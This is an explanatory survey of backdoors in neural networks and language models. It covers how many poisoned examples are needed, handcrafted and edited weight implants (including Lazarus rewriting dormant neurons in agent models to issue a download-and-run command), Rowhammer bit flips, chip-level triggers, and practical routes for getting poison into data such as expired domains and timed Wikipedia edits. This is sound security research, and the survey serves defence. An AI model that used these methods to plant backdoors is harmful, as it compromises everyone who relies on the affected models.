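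To separate count from share, they varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They made 161 training runs in all, with four random seeds for each combination near the boundary, and counted the backdoor as installed if the ASR was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even where 750 examples made up 49% of the training data. Installation became common from about 1,000. Grouped by the poisoned share of the data, the same runs look like this:

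| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| Over 65% | 4 | 4 |

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, because the success rate drops from 46% at shares of 25–35% to 35% at shares of 35–45%. That drop could easily be chance, since it occurs in a group of only 17 runs, and the success rate otherwise rises with the share. The failures at a share of 49% are better evidence, since they show that a large share cannot make up for too few poisoned examples.

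The grid is weaker evidence about whether a sufficient number of poisoned examples would still work as a tiny share of the training data. With at most 3,181 benign conversations, 1,000 poisoned ones always made up at least 24% of the data, and every run with a share under 15% had fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The amount of benign data also varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Since each run made two passes over its own data, runs with more data also took more gradient steps.

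Near the boundary, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign conversations had attack success rates of 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7%, so a single threshold is a simplification. The runs' final training losses were almost identical, and a developer could not have used the loss to tell the failed backdoor from the working ones.

The share of poisoned conversations did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. With 795 benign conversations, the typical model with an installed backdoor issued the malicious command on 94% of ordinary requests. An attacker therefore also needs enough clean data, which someone else's large dataset would already contain.

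### Why the thresholds differ

The counts come from quite different tasks:

| Setting | Payload | Poisoned examples needed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 600M to 13B | Gibberish | More than 100; 250 was enough | Perplexity up by more than 50 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answering in German | 50 to 90 | ASR above 80% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B | Extra command | At least 750, usually 1,000 or more | ASR of at least 90% |

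Fine-tuning alone does not explain the higher figure for Qwen3-4B, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was also fine-tuned and needed fewer than 100 examples. Repetition does not explain it either, because Qwen3-4B was trained on each example twice, so its 750 examples were used 1,500 times in total, while the other experiments used each example once.

The payload is a more likely reason. Almost any sequence of random tokens counts as gibberish, and each poisoned document contains hundreds of these tokens to learn from. The agent, however, has to produce one particular command, usually alongside the correct one, and that command is only a small part of a long conversation.

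The trigger also differs. Souly and colleagues used a string that almost never appears in ordinary text, so clean documents contain almost no counterexamples. In the SilentCall data, every benign conversation also has a date, from one of six earlier years. Apart from the date, the poisoned and benign versions of a conversation are identical up to the malicious command. The model has to learn to respond to only one year, and the benign examples train it not to respond to dates in general.

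Differences in training method may have contributed too. Pallakonda and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, whereas the pretraining experiments adjusted all the weights. Nobody has varied the payload, trigger and training method one at a time, so we don't know how much of the gap each accounts for.

### How strong the trigger has to be

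An attacker with few poisoned examples could compensate with a more conspicuous trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate this trade-off for a model simple enough to solve exactly.

In their model, the inputs form two clouds of points, one for each class, with random Gaussian variation around each centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in a chosen direction, and gives them the other class's label. The direction is the trigger and α is its strength. The classifier computes

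f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and chooses a class by the sign of f. The squared term is its one learned feature, and u is the direction to which that feature responds. Seddik and Seddik compare a model with frozen features, in which β is zero and only the linear part can learn, with a model whose feature has adapted to the trigger.

With frozen features, training shifts the weight along the trigger direction in proportion to πα, because a fraction π of one class has moved a distance α. A triggered test input has moved the same distance, so its score changes in proportion to πα². To keep the same ASR as π shrinks, the attacker has to keep πα² constant, so α must grow as π^(−1/2).

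With a learned feature, the relevant quantity is the squared distance. The poisoned points give this squared term a weight β proportional to πα². The term is about α² on a triggered input, so the score changes by an amount proportional to πα⁴. To keep that change constant as π shrinks, α only has to grow as π^(−1/4).

If the poison fraction π is 100 times smaller, the trigger has to be √100 = 10 times stronger with frozen features, but only 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times stronger with a learned feature. In an example with handwritten 3s and 8s, where 1% of the source class was poisoned and the trigger had strength 1, the attack success rate (ASR) was 15% with frozen features and 97% with the learned feature. In both cases, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to π², so it is negligible when π is small. The ASR has a ceiling below 100% however strong the trigger is. If the classifier without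 poison is 93.3% accurate, the ceiling for small π is about 98.5%.

The exact solution applies to a greatly simplified case with two classes, Gaussian data, one squared feature and effectively unlimited training data. Seddik and Seddik set the feature's direction to the one best suited to the trigger instead of deriving it from training, although when they did train it, it kept between 60% and 95% of the best possible overlap. They also assume that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. Their main tests poisoned 1% to 36% of one class and used 10,000 points drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to image datasets, so the data largely met the theory's assumptions by construction. When they trained a neural network in both regimes, learning features again reduced the trigger strength needed at every poison fraction. None of this work involved a language model, and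 the poison fractions were thousands of times larger than 0.00016%.

Seddik and Seddik's result does not imply a near-constant count, although they present it as a mechanism for one. Under their formulas, an attacker using a trigger of fixed strength must poison a fixed share of the training data. From the 600M to the 13B model, the share made up by 250 documents falls about 22-fold, so the trigger would have to be 4.7 times stronger under the older assumption of frozen features, or 2.2 times stronger with a learned feature, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout.

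The mismatch may come from the clean data. In the Gaussian model, clean points vary at random along every direction, including the trigger's, so each additional clean point adds a little evidence that the trigger's direction does not determine the class. In the two-feature model, clean examples never contain the trigger, so they cannot supply this evidence. The same is nearly true of a rare string in web text. If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned examples needed should stay closest to constant for triggers that never appear in clean data, and vary more for common words, natural objects or dates.

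Other theoretical work also finds that the effect of poison depends on particular conditions. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a larger poison fraction makes a model respond more to the trigger direction if the training trigger is weak, but can make it respond less if the trigger is strong. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives scaling exponents that differ between regimes. These results don't contradict the experiments with 250 documents, but they are reasons not to expect one law for every attack.

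### How far the near-constant count extends

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant covers a 20-fold range of clean data in pretraining and a 100-fold range in fine-tuning. Nobody has shown this for pretraining above 13B parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that frontier models are much larger, and that producing gibberish with 250 documents does not show that the same number could teach such a model to steal data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder payloads, such as insecure code or bypassed safety guardrails. The SilentCall grid supports the caution about payloads, though only for fine-tuning a small model. A complex payload still had a threshold in the number of examples, but it was several times higher.

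The number can also be lower than 250. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) studied instruction-tuned models poisoned on particular tasks, with budgets of 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. Of 108 models, 53 reached an ASR of at least 60%. Only 36 models had the largest budget, so at least 17 reached that rate with 30 or fewer examples. The other 55 models stayed below 60%, so any single figure for fine-tuning is doubtful.

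The choice of poisoned examples can matter as well as their number. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports experiments that used different samples of poisoned examples, all made to the same specification. The attack success rate was usually fairly stable across samples, but for one model it averaged 63.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points. With so few examples, their exact wording sometimes mattered more than the overall design of the attack.

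The number of poisoned examples needed can also depend on where they fall in the training order, which an outside contributor seldom controls. In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues spread the poisoned documents evenly at random, which they consider more realistic than concentrating them in one place. In fine-tuning, they also tested putting all the poison at the beginning or the end. Poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective, because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor. Poison at the end worked well with 100 or more examples and a constant learning rate, but failed when the learning rate fell towards zero. However, 20 examples at the beginning could install a backdoor, while 20 at the end could not. Souly and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suspect that the earlier clean fine-tuning had changed the weights in a way that made the backdoor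 harder to learn.

All of these figures count examples that reached training, which may be fewer than the attacker published. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting data they control into a training set, and much less by the exact number of examples. It says that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. The experiments did not compare one long page with many short ones, and the results on dense batches suggest that the two might not be equivalent if the text ended up in the same few gradient steps. But almost anyone can easily write 250 documents, so the difference between 250 and 1,000 matters much less to an attacker than whether a developer will train on them.

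## How can a backdoor be written directly into the weights?

An attacker who can write to a model's weights can build a backdoor by choosing a few numbers. Take a classifier for black-and-white images in which each pixel is 1 if it is lit and 0 if it is dark. The network gives every class a score, and the highest score wins. Suppose one unit inside the network is spare, meaning that it has no effect on any score. The attacker picks four pixels as the trigger and makes the spare unit compute

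h = ReLU(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ − 3.5)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. The attacker then adds 20 times h to the score of the target class.

| Lit trigger pixels | Sum minus 3.5 | Output of the unit | Added to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |

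The implant consists of six numbers: four input weights of 1, a bias of −3.5 and an output weight of 20. When all four pixels are lit, it adds 10 to the target class's score. This multiplies the odds of that class by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, raising a probability of 0.1% to about 96%. When three or fewer are lit, the network's output is unchanged. Poisoning, by contrast, slightly changed the weight on the ordinary evidence even in the two-feature model.

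The attacker can also test the implant before anyone else receives the model. The four pixels have only 16 combinations, and only the one with all four lit activates the unit. To estimate how often ordinary images would activate it by accident, the attacker counts the images in a sample that have all four pixels lit, and chooses other pixels if there are too many.

When pixels can be shades of grey, a lower threshold strengthens the unit's response to a faint trigger but can also make it respond to an incomplete one. If a photographed trigger gives four pixels of 0.9, the sum is 3.6 and, with a threshold of 3.5, the unit adds only 2. Lowering the threshold to 3.2 raises that to 8, but three fully lit pixels and a fourth at 0.3 then also add 2.

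### Finding room in a trained network

The toy unit is an AND gate because it activates only when all four pixels are on. A threshold of 0.5 would make it an OR gate, and a unit that computes ReLU(1 − p) is a NOT gate. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, build each gate from a single neuron and note that an attacker could combine the gates to express any condition. Their example activates when one input is on and another is off.

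A trained network seldom has a unit that does nothing, so Hong and colleagues look for units that it can do without. They set each neuron's output to zero in turn and keep the ones whose loss does not lower accuracy on a small sample of images. In the convolutional networks they studied, they could alter about 90% of the filters one at a time with a drop in accuracy of less than 5%. (A filter is a small grid of weights that responds wherever part of the image matches its pattern.)

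From these candidates, they choose the neurons whose outputs differ most between clean and triggered images. They increase the weights leading into them until the two sets of outputs overlap by less than 1%, then set the bias to

b = −μ − k·σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values on clean images, and k is between about 1 and 3. This does the job of the −3.5 in the toy implant. If the clean values follow a bell curve, k = 2 leaves the neuron active on about 2.3% of clean images. Finally, they increase the weights from these neurons to the target class. In the convolutional layers, they can replace a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, which respond strongly when the trigger appears.

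The attacker can also adapt the trigger to the network. For the larger networks, Hong and colleagues adjusted the trigger's pixels until it produced a large change at an inner layer, then changed only the weights in later layers. Someone who poisons a dataset without seeing the model cannot tailor the trigger to the victim's exact network in this way.

Across four image datasets, the handcrafted backdoors reached an ASR of at least 96% and lowered clean accuracy by at most about three percentage points. These results exclude combinations of network and trigger for which neither handcrafting nor poisoning worked. On a laptop, writing the backdoor took minutes for the smaller networks and about an hour for the largest.

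Hong and colleagues needed 50 to 250 sample images to handcraft a backdoor, while their poisoning baseline altered 5% to 20% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, handcrafting reached an attack success rate of 100% with 50 images, and poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a comparable result. The handcrafting attacker only measures the network's responses to the 50 images, whereas the network is trained on the poisoned ones. The baseline also used more poisoned images than Turner and colleagues did on the same dataset.

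### Retraining a finished model

An attacker can also use gradient descent to find the changes. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to a 2018 attack by Liu and colleagues on trained image models. The attacker selects some of the model's neurons, generates a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains the model so that activating those neurons produces the payload. The retraining uses generated data, so the attacker doesn't need the original training set.

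Many victims then fine-tune the model for their own task, which changes the weights again. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) planted backdoors in language models and found that they worked after the victim's fine-tuning. The most effective version reached an attack success rate of up to 100%, even when the attacker knew neither the victim's dataset nor the training settings. The term "weight poisoning" can be misleading, because the victim's fine-tuning data is clean.

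### Editing one association

A third method comes from research on correcting facts in language models. A language model contains feed-forward layers, which process the representation of each token separately. Such a layer multiplies an incoming vector k by a table of weights W, and editing methods treat the layer as a store in which k is a key and Wk is the value it retrieves. To make one key k* retrieve a new value v*, the simplest edit is

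W′ = W + (v* − W·k*) · k*ᵀ / (k*·k*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v* − W·k*) · (k*·k) / (k*·k*)

so a key that has no overlap with k* gets its old value, and a key with an overlap of one tenth gets a tenth of the change. Mathematicians call this a rank-one update. Published editing methods add further terms to protect ordinary inputs.

*BadEdit* (2024) applied this kind of editing to backdoors. The key is the layer's representation of the trigger, and the value leads to the payload. If the layer represented the trigger much like ordinary text, the edit would also affect how the model handles that text, which is one reason to choose an unusual trigger.

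Later methods edit the weights to make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger. Some also require the edited weights W′ to give the same result as the original weights W on a set of recorded clean inputs. This is called a null-space constraint, because multiplying any of those inputs by the weight change, W′ − W, gives zero. The guarantee covers only the recorded inputs and their linear combinations.

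A rank-one update to a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights can change all 16 million entries, even though 8,000 numbers are enough to describe it. The toy implant changes only six weights, but it changes some of them by a lot, so the number of weights an edit changes is a poor guide to how far it moves each one.

### One neuron for each word

Zeng and colleagues report that edits of this kind lose exact control over the output as the target text gets longer. Their method, Lazarus, is much closer to the toy implant. It looks for dormant neurons in the last feed-forward layer, whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions, and rewrites each one to produce one token of the target text.

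In the models they used, a neuron's activity is

a(h) = silu(g·h) × (u·h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the vector that enters the layer, and g and u are two sets of the neuron's weights. The silu function is a smooth version of ReLU. It gives 7.997 at z = 8 and −0.003 at z = −8, so the neuron's output is close to zero below its threshold but never exactly zero. A third set of weights determines which tokens the neuron makes more likely. The attacker chooses g so that the first neuron activates only when the trigger is in the text and the payload is due to begin. The second neuron activates once the model has produced the first token, and so on, so a payload of P tokens takes about P neurons.

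Zeng and colleagues calculated the new weights from recorded agent sessions and refined them with a few hundred steps of gradient descent on the edited neurons alone. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open model for command-line tasks, they rewrote seven of the layer's more than 12,000 neurons. Using 23 sessions, they reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.8%, and the payload never appeared in the benign sessions they tested. The payload was a short command that downloads and runs a script, so a few tokens could let the attacker do anything the agent had permission to do.

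Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, was harder to control. With six edited neurons, the attack succeeded 51.0% of the time using 23 sessions and 83.7% of the time using about 2,400. Zeng and colleagues call this model "equally vulnerable". These figures do not support that claim, although a backdoor that works half the time could still do serious damage.

According to Zeng and colleagues, in February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, autonomously came up with the idea of rewriting dormant neurons and chaining them. The researchers spent the following months formalising and testing it.

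*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* has a language model make the whole edit. All five language models it tested backdoored a small digit classifier, but only GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded on all three targets. Astra changed just six parameters in the digit classifier.

The largest target was a model with 494 million parameters, fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. Astra changed 119,300 of its weights, or 0.02%, and the edited model put all 1,710 triggered articles in the attacker's category. Clean accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. Poisoned fine-tuning also reached an ASR of 100%, with a clean accuracy of 94.02%, but changed 99.84% of the weights. The backdoor did not require all those changes. Gradient descent moves nearly every weight a little whatever the training data, and clean fine-tuning had altered more than 99.99% of them. The task was easier than the one in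 Lazarus, since the edited model only had to favour one of four labels.

### A trial on 18 language models

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* tried one insertion procedure on 18 models from 14 architecture families, with between 124 million and 31 billion parameters. At each step, the procedure computes how every weight affects the probability of the payload when the trigger is present. It picks the row of weights with the largest gradient and changes that row by

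ΔW = −α · σ · ĝ

where ĝ is the gradient scaled to length one, σ is the standard deviation of the weights in the row, and α is the step size, usually 0.05. The procedure then repeats the calculation on the altered model. Gradients were essential here, since random changes never produced the payload in 500 steps on the three models where the study compared them.

The payload in the main trials was a short marker word. An attempt counted as a success if the exact marker appeared anywhere in one generated continuation, which is a much weaker measure than an attack success rate over many prompts. At the listed step size, 8 of the 18 attempts succeeded.

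The clearest success was on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters. The marker appeared after 300 steps, which took 332 seconds. A saved copy of the altered model differed from the original in 6,092 entries, or about 0.0002% of the total.

To see whether the altered model still behaved normally, the study compared its predictions with the original's on eight fixed prompts. It used KL divergence, which is

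D = Σ p · log(p/q)

where p is the original model's probability for a possible next token and q is the altered model's. The sum runs over all possible tokens and is zero if the two models agree exactly. Phi-2's average was 0.000015, about the same as shifting an even choice between two tokens to 50.27% and 49.73%. The most likely next token was the same at every position tested. This is good evidence that the edit did not damage the model broadly, but eight prompts are far too few to estimate how often the marker would appear by accident or whether the model got worse at some particular task.

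The other successes look less like working backdoors:

| Model | Short marker | Longer structured output | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Yes, 300 steps | No, 10,000 steps | 0.000015 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes, 725 steps | No, 5,000 steps | 0.133 |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes, 561 steps | Not reported | 4.678 |
| GPT-2 | Yes, 326 steps | Yes, 2,381 steps | 0.926 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes, 1,377 steps | Yes, 2,581 steps | Not reported |
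| Qwen3-8B | Yes, 1,144 steps | Yes, 3,148 steps | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No, 5,000 steps | No, 5,000 steps | Not reported |

Of the eight models that produced the marker, four have a drift measurement, and only Phi-2 among them stayed below the study's limit of 0.01. Altering Phi-4-mini badly damaged it, raising its perplexity on the reference prompts from about 33 to 10,894. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so the number of models that produced the marker overstates how often the procedure created a backdoor.

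The longer payload was text formatted as a request to use a software tool. Only three of the ten models tested on it produced the exact text, and Phi-2 was not among them. The study did not test whether an agent would carry out the request.

The failures do not show that the other models are resistant. OLMo-2-7B and gpt-oss-20b produced the marker when the step size was larger. Gemma-2-2B failed with one trigger but succeeded with three others. The attempt on Mamba-2, a model with a different architecture, stopped after 108 steps. Gemma-4-31B also failed, but Zeng and colleagues report that Lazarus works on its instruction-tuned version. Each result comes from a single attempt, and the settings varied between models, so the differences may come as much from the procedure as from the architecture.

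### Flipping bits in memory

Computers store weights as bits, and flipping a single bit can greatly change a weight. For example, a weight stored as the eight-bit signed integer 5 becomes −123 if its leading bit flips. An attacker who flips the right bits while the model is in memory can therefore add a backdoor without changing the file on disk.

Rowhammer is a way to cause such flips from software. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, which they refresh regularly. As *DeepHammer* (2020) explains, activity in nearby rows of memory can make a cell leak charge, and the bit flips if the cell loses enough charge before the next refresh. Repeatedly accessing the rows on both sides of the target usually causes the most flips.

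*TBT* (2019) describes a way to find bits in a network's stored weights that create a backdoor when flipped. The method ranks neurons by their influence on the target class, designs a trigger that drives the highest-ranked neurons to large values, and then searches for a small set of bits to flip so that the network assigns inputs containing the trigger to that class. In an image classifier stored in 88 million bits, flipping 84 caused the network to assign 92% of triggered test images to the target class.

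An attacker who knows which bits to flip may be unable to flip them on a real memory chip. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, criticise earlier work for simulating flips that real hardware often cannot produce. They included the hardware's limits in their search, optimised the trigger along with the weights, and carried out the attack on an actual machine. Ten flips among 2.2 million bits gave an attack success rate of 92%, with clean accuracy above 89%. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), the bits an attacker can flip vary from one device to the next. A plan that works on the attacker's machine may therefore fail on the victim's, whereas an edited model file has the same weights on every machine.

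### When part of the backdoor is outside the weights

The toy implant needs a spare unit. If the network has none, the attacker could add one, but that would add a row to the layer and change the architecture. Rewriting an existing unit leaves the published architecture unchanged.

HAMLOCK, the attack by Amgain and colleagues that splits a backdoor between a model and a chip, lies on the other boundary. If the toy implant were split this way, the ReLU would stay in the model and the multiplication by 20 would move into the hardware. The simplest version of HAMLOCK alters one neuron in the first layer. It sets the neuron's weights to zero outside the area where the trigger will appear, so the rest of the picture doesn't affect the neuron, and matches the signs of the remaining weights to the trigger. The neuron's output is then above a threshold when the trigger is present and below it otherwise.

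The chip only has to check whether the threshold was crossed. Computers store a number like this as a sign, an exponent that gives its rough size, and further digits. For this check, one circuit reads the sign bit or the eight exponent bits, and a second circuit then increases the exponent of the target class's score. The version with three neurons in different layers activates only if all three exceed their thresholds, which makes accidental activation less likely.

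Amgain and colleagues first tried to attach such a circuit to a model backdoored by ordinary data poisoning. This failed because poisoning had spread the response to the trigger over many neurons, so no single neuron clearly separated triggered images from clean ones. The circuit needed one neuron that did so reliably, and the attackers could create it only by writing to the weights.

Changing the weights lowered clean accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points, with the largest drop on ImageNet. The attack applies to chips designed for particular devices, and Amgain and colleagues exclude general-purpose processors and graphics cards. The attacker must control both the chip and the weights, which a malicious manufacturer could do if a customer sends it a clean model to install.

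### What the attacker controls

Someone who poisons data has to accept whatever backdoor the victim's training produces. The four SilentCall runs with identical amounts of data show how much the result can vary, and the attacker may never learn which result they got. An attacker who supplies the finished weights can train four models, measure them all and deliver the best. Hong and colleagues' attacker could also run a known detector on each version and change the settings until the model passed, which took fewer than ten tries. Some other implants come with proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find them.

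An attacker who writes to the weights directly also doesn't have to overcome correctly labeled training examples that contain the trigger. In the toy implant, the attacker sets the weight to 20, and it stays there unless someone trains the model further. The attacker can adjust the threshold to trade missed triggers against accidental activations, and can measure both on the same model that the victim will receive.

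But the attacker has to guess how the victim will use the model, and tests based on a wrong guess are less reliable. Agent programs require commands in different formats, and a payload in the wrong format does nothing. When Zeng and colleagues tested an edited model in an agent format they had not used to fit the edit, it produced the exact malicious action 40% of the time.

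## Who is in a position to carry out each attack?

An attacker's position limits which attacks they can use. Someone who can only comment on a news site cannot edit a model file. An attacker who uploads a finished model can alter its weights directly, so they don't have to get poisoned data past a developer's filters.

| Position | Can change | Has to know | Can test the result first? | Reaches |
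|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a public web page | Text and images that a crawler may collect | Which pages end up in datasets, and sometimes when | Only on a substitute model | Users of every model trained on the dataset |
| Data contractor | Examples and their labels or ratings | The client's task and format | Only on a substitute model | Users of the client's models |
| Insider in the training pipeline | Data, settings, code and saved weights | The developer's own checks | Usually | Everyone who uses the developer's model |
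| Publisher on a model hub | All the weights in the upload, and any code that comes with them | What downloaders want and how they will run it | Yes, on the exact file | Downloaders, and users of anything they build on the model |
| Person with write access to deployed weights | The weights that one service runs | The model's architecture and the service's format | Yes, on a copy | Users of that service |
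| Party with access to the hardware | Bits in memory, or the circuits of a chip | The weights and the particular device | Partly, on a similar device | Users of the affected machines |

A substitute model is a model that the attacker trains on the same poison to predict how the victim's model will respond. The prediction is only rough, because even training runs with identical amounts of poison can turn out very differently, as in the SilentCall experiments.

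### Buying expired domains

Much of the research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can get examples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider would do it.

Many image datasets are too large to distribute as files, or raise copyright or privacy problems, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The images at those addresses can change after the list is published. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put new images at the old addresses.

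At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of captioned images each, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. With $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. The attacker doesn't have to wait years for domains to expire. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some domains had expired before the dataset was released. Carlini and colleagues checked it on the day of its release and found that 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that they could have bought for less than $1,000.

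The attacker controls the images but not the captions. To test whether that is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, a filter for sexual content flagged a harmless image more than 90% of the time. The replaced images had to have suitable captions, and the budget for the domains was $1,000, so $60 would buy some control over the dataset but not this attack. Neither test planted a backdoor, because each changed the answer for one particular image, but an attacker with the same access could add a trigger to the images.

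The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests to those domains. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which keep whatever each article contained when it was copied.

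Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict that moment. The English Wikipedia took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The predicted time for article i is therefore

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

where t_0 is the start of the current snapshot and "prev" marks the times from the previous one. If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 07:20, and the next one starts at 02:00, the attacker should expect it to reach the article at about 09:20. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the estimated true time.

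About 32% of the reversions in Wikipedia's records came more than an hour after the edit, which means many edits would last long enough to be included in a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For the other languages they studied, estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

Carlini and colleagues calculated these figures from past edits and did not edit Wikipedia themselves. They acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on offending accounts would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%. An attacker who needed only a few hundred documents could stay far below that figure anyway, because English Wikipedia has millions of articles.

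### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the expired domains and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short value calculated from a file. With a function such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. A user can hash each downloaded image and discard it if the result differs from the published hash.

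The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes. Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool, but the check protects only users who run it. The publishers of three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

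Strict checking can also discard many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images originally in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash check would reject the other 1.8 million, though most had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design poisoned images to match it.

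Carlini and colleagues proposed saving Wikipedia's articles in random order during each snapshot. If a snapshot took 24 hours and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, 89.5% of articles would be safe from a malicious edit made at a random time. They also proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

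### Commenting on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a small part of the web text that developers use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. They studied an attacker who uses a program to post comments on many ordinary websites without knowing which pages a crawler will visit.

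A comment reaches the training set only if the page accepts comments, the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the page passes the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their copies of the pages and ran the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. The overall chance is

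0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, the number that was enough to install a backdoor in Anthropic's pretraining experiments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

That estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. It assumes that an attacker can post on every page with a comment system, although some sites require an account or have moderators who delete spam. It also combines results from two kinds of poison. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 pages with such short comments would plant the same backdoor.

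Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed poison meant to produce gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims meant to change a model's opinions. An attacker can run published filters on poisoned text beforehand to check whether it is likely to be removed. Automated adverts would fail this kind of check because their text doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers extract.

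### Contractors and insiders

A data contractor supplies data the client has asked for, so the contractor doesn't have to get it past a web crawler. Unlike the buyer of an expired domain, the contractor also controls the labels. Rando and Tramèr's attack required poisoning about 5% of comparisons. One annotator among hundreds might never rate that many, but a company that supplies the whole dataset could easily poison that share.

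An insider who runs the developer's training can also choose the learning rate and when the model sees the poisoned data, check the saved weights during training, and restart if the backdoor fails. The same person could instead leave the data clean and edit the weights just before release.

An insider's backdoor can reach every user of the model, which is released under the developer's trusted name. But an insider has more to lose than an anonymous commenter, because access logs and colleagues' reviews may narrow the suspects to a few people, unless the insider can also alter the logs.

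### Publishing a backdoored model

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, and upload a model. A developer can then download it with one line of code and connect it to tools such as a command line. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* warns that a model can be connected this way without anyone first testing how it behaves.

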